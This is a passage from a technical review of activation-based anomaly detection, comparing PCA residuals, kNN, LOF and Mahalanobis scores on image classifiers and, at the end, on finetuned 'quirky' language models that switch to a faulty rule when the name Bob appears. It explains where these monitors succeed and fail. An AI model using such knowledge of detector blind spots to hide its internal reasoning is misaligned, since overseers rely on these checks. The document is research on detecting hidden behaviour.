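The anomaly at (3, 2) is ten standard deviations out in the second direction, yet after PCA it scores lower than the normal activation. The last column is a residual score, which measures how much of the activation PCA threw away. If U_q holds the kept directions as columns, the residual is

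e(z) = ‖(z − μ) − U_q U_qᵀ (z − μ)‖.

It catches the anomaly at (3, 2) easily and misses the one at (15, 0), which lies entirely in the kept direction.

Kamoi and Kobayashi found a case of this in a real network. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as the anomalies. The first 9 of 512 principal components explained about 70% of the variance around the class means. The class-based Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 93.9% with all the components, 88.1% with the first 9, and 94.1% with only the other 503. In a related experiment without subtracting class means, a classifier using the first 9 components was 94.1% accurate, the same as one using all of them, while a classifier using the rest was only 20.5% accurate. Keeping only the components needed for classification would therefore have discarded the ones that were better at detecting anomalies.

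Dropping low-variance directions from the activations can also help. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tested this by projecting activations onto their leading principal directions before applying existing scores. The tests used four datasets of small images and measured how well each score ranked reliable inputs above unreliable ones. On convolutional networks, the projection improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 comparisons and worsened it in 14. NNGuide, a score based on nearest neighbours, improved in 70% to 80% of comparisons.

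These results don't necessarily conflict with Kamoi and Kobayashi's. A moderate cut can remove the directions with the smallest variances, which are hard to estimate, and still keep many that a cut after the ninth direction would remove. The Mahalanobis distance also didn't improve enough to become one of the leading detectors on those networks.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried a separate set of directions for each class, using the set for the class the network predicts. This improved the PCA residual in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on vision transformers. However, class-specific directions made at least one other score significantly worse on the convolutional networks, so the right projection depends on the score as well as the network.

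### Residuals from a curved reference set

A plain PCA residual assumes that normal activations lie near a flat subspace. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this residual in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* on a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet, with four other image collections as anomalies. The average AUROC was only 57.5%, but normalising the activations' lengths before PCA raised it to 83.9%. They explain that normal and anomalous activations differed in length, so the mean of the normal activations was the wrong centre for the anomalous ones.

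Kernel PCA allows for curvature. One version picks 2,048 reference activations as landmarks and describes each activation by its similarity to them,

exp(−γ ‖z − x‖²),

where x is a landmark, both vectors have length 1, and γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Ordinary PCA on a linear transformation of these similarities then gives the residual. Distant landmarks contribute almost nothing, so the score responds to local structure, although the detector no longer has to search the whole reference set.

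With this version the AUROC rose to 91.0%, against 85.0% for kNN distance and 55.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. It took 0.2 milliseconds per image and 83 megabytes, while kNN took 16 milliseconds and 20 gigabytes. (That comparison gave kNN all 1.28 million reference activations. As Sun and colleagues showed, 1% of them can be enough.)

The choice of landmarks strongly affected the results. Fang and colleagues used the training images on which the classifier was least confident, reasoning that these lie near the edge of the normal region. Random landmarks gave 87.2%, and the images on which the classifier was most confident gave 83.8%. The method's advantage also depends on the network. On a vision transformer, the method reached 88.9%, compared with 86.7% for kNN and 90.7% for the Mahalanobis distance.

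### Random projection

Random projection multiplies each activation by an m × d matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/m. The matrix doesn't depend on the reference set, so the projection isn't biased towards high-variance directions.

On average, a random projection to m dimensions preserves the squared distance between two activations, with a relative error of about √(2/m). For m = 512, the error is about 6% in the squared distance and 3% in the distance. The effect on kNN depends on how much distances vary before the projection. In the example with 4,096 independent Gaussian entries, distances between normal activations vary by only about 1%, so a 3% error is enough to scramble the order of the neighbours. If the activations vary in 20 directions, distances vary by about 16%, and near and far activations can still be told apart.

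Random projection cannot fix a bad metric. Projecting the long, thin cluster onto a line at 45 degrees combines its standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 into a single standard deviation of about 7. The anomaly, which was six standard deviations from the mean, is then only 0.06 standard deviations from it.

A Mahalanobis distance recomputed after the projection also becomes less sensitive. If all directions had equal variance, a displacement of length δ would keep on average m/d of its squared length, while the standard deviation of the score would fall from √(2d) to √(2m). The increase in the score, measured in standard deviations, is therefore multiplied by √(m/d). Going from 4,096 dimensions to 256 divides this increase by four, so the six-standard-deviation displacement that raised the score by 0.4 standard deviations now raises it by 0.1. Even the noisy covariance from 5,000 samples gave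 a larger increase, 0.17. The case for random projection is strongest when the reference set is too small to estimate the full covariance, or when storage is the main constraint.

### Subspace nearest neighbours

PCA and random projection project every activation onto the same subspace. *Adversarial Subspace Generation for Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (2025) contrasts such methods with those that supply several subspaces, for data that no single subspace represents well. Ghosal and colleagues' subspace nearest neighbours (SNN) method selects activation entries separately for each input and class.

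SNN selects entries inside the classifier. An ordinary final layer multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight for class c and adds up the products. SNN adds up only the s largest products. If the entries are 2, 1, 3 and 0.5 and the weights are 1, −1, 0.5 and 1, the products are 2, −1, 1.5 and 0.5. The ordinary class score is 3, while the SNN score with s = 2 is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Ghosal and colleagues train the whole network with this rule so that it learns to recognise each class from a small share of the entries.

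At test time, the detector doesn't use the selection. It normalises the length of the full activation and computes the ordinary kNN distance to the training activations. SNN thus trains a network to produce activations that suit kNN, so it can't be applied to an existing model without retraining.

In the main experiments, Ghosal and colleagues used a DenseNet-101 classifier with 342 entries, kept a quarter of the products and set k to 20. The table shows FPR95, with AUROC in brackets.

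| Normal images | Anomalies | SNN | Plain kNN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Six other collections (average) | 31.3% (90.8%) | 47.2% (85.3%) | 56.9% (80.3%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Six other collections (average) | 15.0% (97.2%) | 18.5% (96.4%) | 44.6% (82.6%) |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 50.1% (89.8%) | 58.3% (87.9%) | 87.7% (78.9%) |

Classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at about 75%. On a ResNet-50, SNN improved less on kNN, lowering FPR95 from 53.1% to 46.0%. SNN also beat kNN on all four sets of anomalies when the normal images came from a hundred ImageNet classes. The retrained network also lowered the Mahalanobis distance's FPR95, from 44.6% to 34.7% on CIFAR-10 but only from 56.9% to 55.1% on CIFAR-100.

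On CIFAR-100, choosing the entries at random gave an FPR95 of 42.2%, and choosing those with the smallest products gave 64.0%. Random selection still beat plain kNN, but most of the gain came from selecting relevant entries. Every share of entries below 100% that Ghosal and colleagues tried also beat kNN. Selecting a quarter of the entries worked best, and selecting 5% was noticeably worse.

The reason for SNN's gain is less certain than the gain itself. Ghosal and colleagues motivate SNN with their bound on kNN density estimates, which improves as the number of dimensions falls. But the detector still measures distance over all 342 entries, so the bound can explain the gain only if training makes the activations vary in fewer directions, which the experiments do not measure directly.

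There appears to be no published independent re-test of SNN. Later work uses learned subspaces in other ways. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) trains a network to place normal inputs near one subspace and example outliers near another, then scores new inputs by their reconstruction errors. Unlike SNN, this method requires outliers for training. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for class-specific subspaces in networks that are already trained.

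### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The code it produces lists the strength of every direction in the dictionary, so it usually has far more entries than the activation, nearly all of them zero. Researchers use these codes mainly because single directions sometimes correspond to recognisable concepts.

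Raw codes are poorly suited to distance-based detectors. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared the active directions in a vision transformer for pairs of images from the same class. Directions active in both images made up only about 9% of those active in either, so about one in six of an image's active directions was also active in the other. Two codes of length 1 with no active directions in common are always √2 apart, whatever the images show, so the distances give kNN little information. A covariance over thousands of mostly zero entries is also hard to estimate.

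One solution is to compare an input's code with the mean code for its predicted class. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, score each input by the cosine similarity between the two, averaged over several layers. With ImageNet as the normal data and eight collections of unfamiliar images, the method's AUROC on a vision transformer averaged 92.4%, against 89.4% for the class-based Mahalanobis distance and 87.4% for kNN. On a ResNet-50, its lead over the best alternative was only 0.3 points. Part of the advantage may come from using several layers, since kNN also improved substantially when they gave it the intermediate ones.

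Shin and Kim keep the dictionary directions but discard the codes. For each class, they find the 16 directions that are most active on average and project length-normalised activations onto the subspace those directions span. They then compute the Mahalanobis distance in that subspace, using the class's own mean and covariance. Estimating a 16-by-16 covariance matrix takes far fewer examples than estimating a 2,048-by-2,048 one. They add this distance, at half weight, to the score of an existing detector.

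The combination improved the AUROC for anomalies that closely resemble the normal classes in all 126 pairings of 18 detectors with seven networks. For kNN, the AUROC rose from 73.9% to 78.6% on a vision transformer and from 68.6% to 75.3% on a ResNet-50. For the class-based Mahalanobis distance, it rose from 79.0% to 80.9% and from 55.4% to 68.5% on the same two networks.

Neither a random 16-dimensional subspace nor 16 directions picked at random from the dictionary gave this improvement over a strong Mahalanobis baseline. The benefit therefore depends on which directions are chosen, not only on having few of them. PCA within each class came closer to the same improvement but was less consistent across networks. All of this relies on class labels, which open-ended text does not have.

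Training can also leave much of the autoencoder's dictionary unused. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that over 70% of the dictionary was dead, meaning it never activated, on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. Almost none of it was dead on GPT-2 with the same settings. The cause was activation entries whose mean is large relative to their variation. The autoencoder can recover by learning the mean, but this is very slow when the mean is large, which is a good reason to centre activations first.

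### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is a non-linear form of whitening. It trains an invertible function f so that the transformed reference activations follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The anomaly score is

−log p(z) = ½ ‖f(z)‖² − log |det J(z)| + constant,

where J(z) is the matrix of derivatives of f at z, and its determinant measures how much f stretches space there. For ordinary whitening this stretching is the same everywhere, so the score ranks activations exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does.

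Transforming the activations with a flow and then scoring them with kNN or Mahalanobis distance can miss outliers, because these scores leave out the determinant. Suppose the reference set is an equal mixture of two clusters on a line, centred at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect flow that preserves order maps the empty midpoint to 0, the centre of the new Gaussian, and the centre of the right-hand cluster to about 0.67. Both methods then miss the midpoint, because it has the lowest possible Mahalanobis distance and lies where the transformed reference points are densest. With the determinant included, −log p is 13.4 at the midpoint and 1.6 at the cluster's centre.

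A flow is therefore better used as a score itself than as preprocessing for another score. It also cannot reduce the number of dimensions, because an invertible function has to keep them all.

### Why UMAP and t-SNE plots do not show density

UMAP and t-SNE plot high-dimensional data in two dimensions and are designed to keep neighbours together. They are also designed to remove differences in density, so running kNN or LOF on the plotted points doesn't work, even though the plots often show normal and anomalous activations as separate clusters.

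t-SNE turns the distance D between two points into a similarity based on exp(−D²/2σ²). It chooses σ separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. If one isolated cluster is a copy of another at ten times the scale, σ is ten times larger there and the similarities come out identical. The plot has no information about which cluster was denser, yet that is exactly what LOF needs.

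UMAP subtracts the distance to a point's nearest neighbour before computing similarities, so the nearest neighbour always gets the highest possible similarity, whether it is 0.1 or 100 units away. As a result, a lone outlier can end up right beside a cluster. The layout also depends on the random starting positions, and standard t-SNE cannot place a new activation without recomputing the layout.

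These plots can still suggest what to test. Karmacharya and colleagues used UMAP to show that corrupted images looked more distinct at the middle layers of a vision transformer than at the last one, but calculated their anomaly scores from the codes themselves.

### Choosing the number of dimensions without anomalies

PCA is usually set to keep a fixed share of the variance, but recommended shares vary. Fang and colleagues needed more than 99% for kernel PCA with landmarks, and a lower share for a version based on random features. *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024) suggests 90% for a detector that uses a diffusion model. The share of variance measures how well PCA reconstructs normal activations, but it gives little information about where anomalies differ from them.

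A safer approach keeps the discarded part in the score. The builder uses the exact variances for the first q directions and a single average variance, v, for all the others:

P(z) = l₁²/λ₁ + … + l_q²/λ_q + (l²_{q+1} + … + l_d²)/v.

This model, known as probabilistic PCA, combines a Mahalanobis distance with a residual. In the two-direction example with q = 1, it gives the two anomalies their full scores of 101 and 25. The builder can choose q in the same way as the amount of shrinkage, by computing the average log-likelihood of held-out normal activations,

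−½ [log λ₁ + … + log λ_q + (d − q) log v + P(z)] + constant,

for several values of q. Too small a q lumps together directions with quite different variances, and too large a q trusts variances that are mostly sampling noise. The held-out likelihood penalises both.

For a local score, the builder can use the same q, whiten the kept directions, compute the kNN distance in them, and set a separate threshold on the residual. If each threshold accepts 97.5% of normal inputs, the two together flag at most 5% of normal inputs.

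A second check is to test settings on artificial anomalies. Ghosal and colleagues chose the share of products and the number of neighbours by testing how well each setting separated normal images from random noise images. On CIFAR-100, the share chosen this way was also the one that worked best on the real anomalies. A builder could also add displacements of a known size to held-out activations, some along high-variance directions and some along low-variance ones, and reject any q that makes either kind undetectable.

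Both methods still depend on a guess about the anomalies. Random noise is much easier to distinguish from normal photographs than a photograph of an unfamiliar animal is. Similarly, a detector for language models tuned on shuffled words may do badly on a fluent prompt that triggers Bob's rule. The held-out likelihood uses no information about anomalies. In the two-direction example, the normal activations don't indicate whether to expect an anomaly at (3, 2) or at (15, 0).

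## Tests on image classifiers

Most direct comparisons of kNN and the Mahalanobis distance use image classifiers, with photographs from other collections as the anomalies. kNN appeared to be the better score in 2022, but by 2025 the Mahalanobis distance performed better, largely because researchers had begun to divide activations by their length before computing the distance. Percentages in this section are FPR95, where lower is better, unless marked as AUROC.

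### kNN takes the lead in 2022

Sun and colleagues compared the scores on the same networks, using activations from the penultimate layer. They also tried the smaller layer that contrastive training adds after it, but the penultimate layer worked better on every set of anomalies. From ten values of k between 1 and 5,000, they chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The best kNN score on ImageNet was therefore not very local, because ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class and a neighbourhood of 1,000 activations is nearly as large as a whole class.

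Some of the networks had standard training, which optimizes a network only to give the correct class. Others had supervised contrastive training, which also optimizes it to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. For the contrastive networks, the Gaussian method used for comparison was SSD+, which combines this kind of training with a Mahalanobis distance.

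| Normal images | Training | kNN | Gaussian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 29.2% | 37.9% (Mahalanobis) |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive | 11.1% | 16.5% (SSD+) |
| ImageNet | Standard | 54.7% | 87.4% (Mahalanobis) |
| ImageNet | Contrastive | 38.5% | 63.2% (SSD+) |

kNN won all four comparisons, and it also won on a vision transformer. But these are averages over four or five collections of anomalies, and the individual results are less one-sided. With standard training on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five collections. It let through 9.2% of the house numbers, for example, while kNN let through 28.0%. It lost on average because it did much worse on the other two, LSUN and Places365, which contain photographs of scenes. It let through 67.7% and 83.5% of those images, compared with 18.5% and 47.8% for kNN.

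On ImageNet with standard training, kNN did well on average mainly because it missed only 10.9% of the photographs of textures. The energy score, which uses only the network's class scores, missed 53.7% of the textures but beat kNN by 4 to 13 points on the other three collections. The Mahalanobis distance was worse than chance on two of those three, with AUROCs of about 42%.

Sun and colleagues attribute SSD+'s poor result on ImageNet to the many classes and complex data, which make it less plausible that each class follows a Gaussian distribution. Later tests make this explanation doubtful.

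### kNN without length normalisation

The kNN result depended on length normalisation. On the contrastive ImageNet network, FPR95 was 38.5% with normalisation and rose by 61 points when Sun and colleagues skipped it. That implies a rate of about 99.5%, so the detector accepted almost every anomaly.

This happened because normal images produced longer activations than anomalies did, and two long activations can be far apart even if they point in similar directions. For example, two normal activations of length 10 at an angle of 40 degrees are 6.8 apart. An anomaly of length 4 might be at an angle of 70 degrees to its nearest reference activation, of length 5, but only 5.2 away from it. kNN would then rate the anomaly as more ordinary than the normal activation. After length normalisation, the distances are 0.68 for the normal activation and 1.15 for the anomaly, so kNN ranks them correctly.

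Anomalies can also cause problems by having unusually high values in a few entries. Sun and colleagues limited these values with ReAct, an existing method that caps every entry at a maximum. This lowered kNN's FPR95 on the contrastive ImageNet network from 38.5% to 26.5%. The change takes one line of code and keeps the same distance measure and number of neighbours.

### LOF does worse than kNN

Sun and colleagues also tested LOF, on the contrastive CIFAR-10 network. It is the only test of LOF in the main image comparisons, and LOF did much worse than kNN:

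| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| kNN | 11.1% | 97.9% |
| PCA | 37.3% | 83.1% |
| LOF | 40.1% | 93.5% |
| One-class support vector machine | 52.3% | 65.2% |
| Isolation forest | 65.5% | 77.0% |

LOF had the second-best AUROC and ranked most pairs correctly, but at the strict threshold it missed nearly four times as many anomalies as kNN. The extended isolation forest had the best average on Bouman and colleagues' tabular datasets, but the standard version did badly here, probably because it splits the data on one entry at a time.

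A likely explanation for LOF's result is that LOF corrects for differences in density between classes, and the classes here hardly differed. Contrastive training makes each class compact, and if all ten are about equally compact, one kNN threshold suits them all. Adjusting for the neighbours' density then adds noise to the score and removes useful information about how far away the activation is. Masking is a less likely explanation because the reference set was the CIFAR-10 training set, which contains no planted anomalies.

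This is a reason to start with kNN, but the test was narrow. LOF used k = 50, the value chosen for kNN, without separate tuning. The network was also trained in a way that suits kNN. A reference set with both dense and sparse regions, such as a mixture of routine and unusual prompts, would be a fairer test of LOF, which is designed for data of uneven density.

### How length distorts the Mahalanobis distance

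In 2025, Müller and Hein found that the Mahalanobis distance has its own problem with the length of activation vectors. In networks where the score performed poorly, such as SwinV2-B, some classes had much longer activation vectors than others.

A shared covariance cannot describe classes whose activations spread out in proportion to their length. Suppose class A has its mean at (5, 0, 0) and class B at (0, 20, 0), with standard deviations in the third entry of 0.5 for A and 2 for B. If the classes are equally common, the shared standard deviation in that entry is about 1.46. An anomaly at (5, 0, 3) is six of class A's own standard deviations from its mean, but it scores only 3/1.46, or about 2.1. A normal member of class B at (0, 20, 4) scores higher, at 4/1.46, or about 2.7, although it is only two of class B's standard deviations from its mean. Dividing each activation by its length gives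 both classes a standard deviation of about 0.1 in the third entry. The anomaly is then about five standard deviations from the mean in that entry, and the normal activation is still about two.

Müller and Hein use the name Mahalanobis++ for the Mahalanobis distance on length-normalised activations. The method estimates the class means and shared covariance from normalised reference activations, and normalises each new activation before scoring it.

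Several measurements support this account of the problem:

- Quantile plots compare the spread of the activations with that of a Gaussian. On SwinV2-B and DeiT3, the raw activations had far more extreme values than a Gaussian would. Normalisation brought them closer to one.
- On the scale where 0 means that every class has the shared variance, normalisation lowered SwinV2-B's score from 0.26 to 0.12 and DeiT3's from 0.24 to 0.15.
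- False alarms became more evenly spread. At the 95% threshold, the normal images that the raw score rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and those that the normalised score rejected came from 728.
- On SwinV2-B, longer activations had higher raw Mahalanobis distances, whether the image was normal or not.

To test the last point, Müller and Hein rescaled the anomalies' activations on that network without changing their direction. The raw score detected every anomaly when the activations were doubled in length, but none when they were halved. It also classified an activation of all zeros as normal, although this is far from the activations of typical images in any class.

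This weakness affects some very easy anomalies, such as plain black or single-colour images. These tend to produce short activations, so the raw Mahalanobis distance can miss them. Müller and Hein used 17 sets of such synthetic images and counted a failure whenever FPR95 was 10% or more. The raw score failed on 10 of the 17 sets with SwinV2-B and on 14 with a vision transformer based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The normalised score did not fail on any set with either network. Normalisation helped less with some networks that had not been pretrained on a larger image collection. With one of these, ConvNeXt-B, it reduced the number of failures only from 16 to 15.

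Activation length can't simply serve as the anomaly score, because anomalies can have either shorter or longer activations than normal images. They were shorter in the network that Sun and colleagues examined. In many of Müller and Hein's networks, photographs of unfamiliar objects had longer activations than normal images, while noise images usually had shorter ones.

### Results on 44 networks

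Müller and Hein then compared the scores on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. They followed the set-up of OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for OOD detection, with five collections of anomalies. The table gives the average over the 44 networks and the results for six of them.

| Network | kNN | Mahalanobis, raw | Mahalanobis, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |
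| SwinV2-B | 40.0% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 67.8% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ViT-B, AugReg | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B, AugReg2 | 47.5% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ViT-L, AugReg | 50.6% | 21.0% | 23.9% |

The normalised Mahalanobis distance beat kNN on all 44 networks. Without normalisation, it still beat kNN on 35 of them, so normalisation widened an existing lead on most modern networks. All the kNN scores used normalised activations and k = 1,000, the value Sun and colleagues had chosen for a ResNet-50. Choosing k separately for each network might have narrowed the gap.

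Normalisation helped other Gaussian scores less. For the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a background distribution, it lowered the average share of anomalies missed from 41.8% to 38.9%. A Gaussian mixture still missed 56.3% of anomalies on normalised activations.

The choice of network affected detection more than the choice of score. The normalised Mahalanobis distance missed 17.7% of anomalies on the best network and 52.5% on the worst, a difference of 35 points, while its average lead over kNN was 14 points. An engineer choosing an image classifier could therefore gain more from a better network than from a better score, but someone who has to monitor a particular model can only change the score.

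All the scores had difficulty with anomalies that resemble the normal classes. On the two collections of such images, kNN missed an average of 69.5% and the normalised Mahalanobis distance missed 52.9%. On the three easier collections, the averages were 35.1% and 23.0%. Some of these misses are not errors, because several of the collections contain images that do belong to ImageNet classes. On NINCO, which researchers have cleaned of such images, the normalised Mahalanobis distance had an even larger lead, missing 42.9% against 61.5% for kNN.

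The normalised Mahalanobis distance had a smaller lead on CIFAR. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, kNN missed 50.9% of anomalies on average over eight networks, compared with 52.5% for the raw Mahalanobis distance and 44.1% for the normalised one. On some of the smaller networks, kNN was level or slightly ahead. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, for instance, kNN missed 45.6% of anomalies and the normalised Mahalanobis distance missed 46.2%, though the Mahalanobis distance had a marginally better AUROC.

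### What this means for the 2022 results

The two studies overlap most closely on the contrastive ResNet-50. On that kind of network, the raw Mahalanobis distance missed 95.5% of anomalies and raw kNN missed about 99.5%. With normalised activations, they missed 44.5% and 47.0% in Müller and Hein's tests. Both scores therefore fail without normalisation and perform about equally with it. Comparing normalised kNN with the raw Mahalanobis distance on such a network mostly measures the effect of normalisation.

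The 2022 comparison may not have made this mistake. Sun and colleagues say they normalised activations for kNN, but they don't say whether they did so for the Gaussian scores. According to Müller and Hein, SSD+ normalises its activations by design. If the 2022 version did too, normalisation can't explain why SSD+ trailed kNN by 25 points on ImageNet. The two studies used different anomalies, which might account for part of the gap. The number of classes is a weaker explanation than it seemed in 2022, since a Gaussian score has now matched kNN on a contrastive network with the same thousand classes.

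The result for standard training is harder to interpret. In 2022, kNN beat the Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-50 that classified 75.1% of images correctly, with 54.7% against 87.4% (lower is better). On the later study's standard ResNet-50, which was 80.9% accurate, the Mahalanobis distance won even without normalisation, with 49.5% against 67.8% for kNN. The better method can therefore differ between two networks with the same architecture, probably because of how they were trained.

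The two ViT-B rows in the table show the effect of training more clearly. Both networks started from the same pretrained model but were finetuned with different learning rates and image augmentations. The raw Mahalanobis distance did far better than kNN on one (25.7% against 54.3%) and worse on the other (54.2% against 47.5%). Results still varied between networks in Shin and Kim's 2026 tests, where the class-based Mahalanobis distance did better than kNN on a vision transformer but worse on a ResNet-50.

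### Where normalisation hurts

Normalisation made the Mahalanobis distance worse at detecting outliers on three of the 44 networks. Two of these are the vision transformers in the table that were trained with AugReg, a tuned combination of augmentation and regularisation. Their activations already varied little in length, and the raw score did not rise with length, so normalisation had nothing to correct and worsened their results by about three points. With the raw score, the ViT-L was among the best networks in the study.

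The third exception is the standard ResNet-50, where the average hides two opposite effects. Normalisation lowered FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on the anomalies that resemble normal classes, but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on the easier ones. Normalisation discards length, which apparently helped to identify the easier anomalies on this network.

These losses are small next to the gains elsewhere, which reached 51 points on the contrastive ResNet-50, so normalising is a sensible default for image classifiers. A builder can check whether it is needed by plotting the lengths of the reference activations for each class. If the lengths are nearly constant, normalising helps little. If they vary a lot, the builder could keep the length information by setting a separate threshold on it, though this would add some false alarms.

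### Center loss and multi-scale activations

Ray (2026) argues in *Don't Collapse Your Features* that tighter classes can make anomalies harder to detect, although the contrastive results might suggest that they always help. The study used center loss, a training penalty that pulls each activation towards the mean of its class. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, removing center loss raised the detector's average AUROC from 93.7% to 94.8%, but classification accuracy fell slightly, from 93.4% to 93.1%.

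Ray suggests two reasons. Tight classes may leave less room between them for anomalies to stand out, and they may make the covariance harder to invert reliably. Both are plausible, but the evidence for the effect itself is weak because Ray trained the version without center loss only once. Five runs with center loss had AUROCs from 92.1% to 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If the other version varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, as large as the reported gain.

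The effect, if real, is compatible with the contrastive results, because center loss only pulls each class together, while contrastive training also pushes different classes apart. On CIFAR-10, contrastive training lowered kNN's FPR95 from 29.2% to 11.1%.

Ray's detector also combines activations from two depths. An early layer with 128 entries responds to texture and colour, and a late one with 512 entries responds more to what the image depicts. The network merges the two sets of activations into a single vector, which the detector normalises before computing the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Using the late layer alone lowered the average AUROC from 93.7% to 92.7%. The drop was larger for house numbers, from 91.6% to 89.9%, which fits the idea that an early layer helps when images differ in style. This comparison also used only one run of each version.

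The full detector beat kNN, with an average AUROC of 94.8% against 89.7%, but it had several advantages. Its final score comes from a small network that combines the Mahalanobis distance with two other measures. Ray trained that network on examples of anomalies, including house numbers and random noise, which were also two of the three kinds of anomaly in the test, though the test images were new. Leaving the house numbers out of training barely changed the average, so they don't explain the lead. But kNN ran on a different, less accurate classifier (87.1% against 93.1%).

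The plain Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of only 67.9% on that weaker classifier. kNN compared activations by angle, which ignores their length, while the Mahalanobis score is described without any normalisation. The comparison may well be uneven in the same way that made the 2022 results hard to interpret.

### What the class labels contribute

In these tests, the Mahalanobis distance uses the class label of every reference image and kNN uses none, which explains some of the Mahalanobis distance's lead. Müller and Hein also tested a score that measures the angle between an activation and one representative vector for each class. This score uses no covariance, but it beat kNN on NINCO with all 44 networks. The average FPR95 over the networks was 61.5% for kNN, about 53% for the angle score and 42.9% for the normalised Mahalanobis distance. The class labels therefore seem to account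 for nearly half of the gap between kNN and the Mahalanobis distance, and the covariance for the rest.

SSD+ uses no labels at the scoring stage because it finds its groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Müller and Hein ran it on a contrastive ResNet-50 with 100, 500 and 1,000 clusters, and it let through between 65.7% and 67.8% of the NINCO images. On their contrastive ResNet-50, kNN let through 65.8%, and the normalised Mahalanobis distance with class labels let through 59.6%. The Gaussian score was no better than kNN when it used clusters instead of labels, at least on this kind of network.

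That matters for language models because open-ended text has no obvious classes. A builder could group prompts by task or topic, but those groups may not match the clusters in the activations as well as a classifier's classes do. Standard training pushes a classifier to separate its classes in the penultimate layer, but training a language model is not guaranteed to separate the groups a builder chooses. The 14-point average lead is therefore a poor guide to how the two scores would compare on text.

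The advice to check activation lengths transfers better to language models, although the builder may first have to remove a common direction or limit very large entries.

The anomalies in these tests were all unfamiliar images, such as textures, scenes and house numbers. No test included a familiar image that the network classified by an unusual internal process, which is what mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch.

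## Tests on language models

Few published tests compare local and global scores on a language model's activations, and the most detailed ones use the quirky models. When both scores combined layers in the same way, the Mahalanobis distance slightly outperformed LOF on one model and roughly matched it on the other. Results depended much more on the model and task than on the score.

### The original Alice and Bob test

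Mallen and colleagues finetuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on twelve tasks each. In the five arithmetic tasks, Bob uses the rule that raises the first digit of the correct result by one. In most of the other tasks, he uses a shortcut that is sometimes right:

- **Population:** does a city have more than a given number of inhabitants? Bob answers yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries.
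- **Hemisphere:** is a city in the Northern Hemisphere? Bob answers yes if it lies east of Greenwich.
- **Sentiment:** is a product review positive? Bob answers yes if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.
- **NLI (natural language inference):** does one sentence imply or contradict another? Bob only checks the second sentence for negation words such as "not" and "never".
- **SciQ:** is the proposed answer to a science question correct? Bob accepts any answer that appears in the accompanying passage.

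The detector's reference set came from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, and the test used the hardest quarter under both names. Difficulty was measured differently for each task. For example, arithmetic questions counted as harder when the numbers were larger, and questions about cities counted as harder when the city was smaller.

Mallen and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations at each layer to predict Alice's answers to the easy questions. They joined the probes' outputs from all layers into one vector and computed its Mahalanobis distance from the reference mean. This vector has only a few dozen entries, so its covariance is much easier to estimate than that of a full activation. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95, and detection was nearly perfect on almost all the tasks where the model had clearly learned two ways of answering.

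When Johnston and colleagues replaced the single pair of names with 16 of each kind, detection was worse or no better on every task except modular addition. In its first research update, EleutherAI reports that the probe method did significantly worse with the extra names, which led the team to try other detectors, including some that score the activations themselves.

Even with the extra names, a detector could still rely on names. The test names are new to the detector, but the models were finetuned on all of them, so a model may have learned an internal signal for "Bob-like name". A detector could pick up that signal without detecting the faulty reasoning. In the first update, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.866 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.856 where they differ. It can therefore detect Bob when his answer is right, as mechanistic anomaly detection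 should, but it may be detecting either his rule or his name.

### LOF against the Mahalanobis distance

Johnston and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first update had already reported results for Mistral, using the same design. The table gives the average AUROC over tasks for scores computed on activations.

| Model and report | LOF | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, first update | 0.846 | 0.871 |
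| Mistral 7B, paper of 2025 | 0.846 | 0.816 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, paper of 2025 | 0.762 | 0.741 |

The two reports agree on LOF for Mistral but disagree on which score is better, probably because they summarise results across layers differently. One option is to average the AUROCs from each layer. The other is to combine each input's scores from all layers into one and compute a single AUROC. Combining usually gives a higher AUROC, because averaging includes the layers where detection fails.

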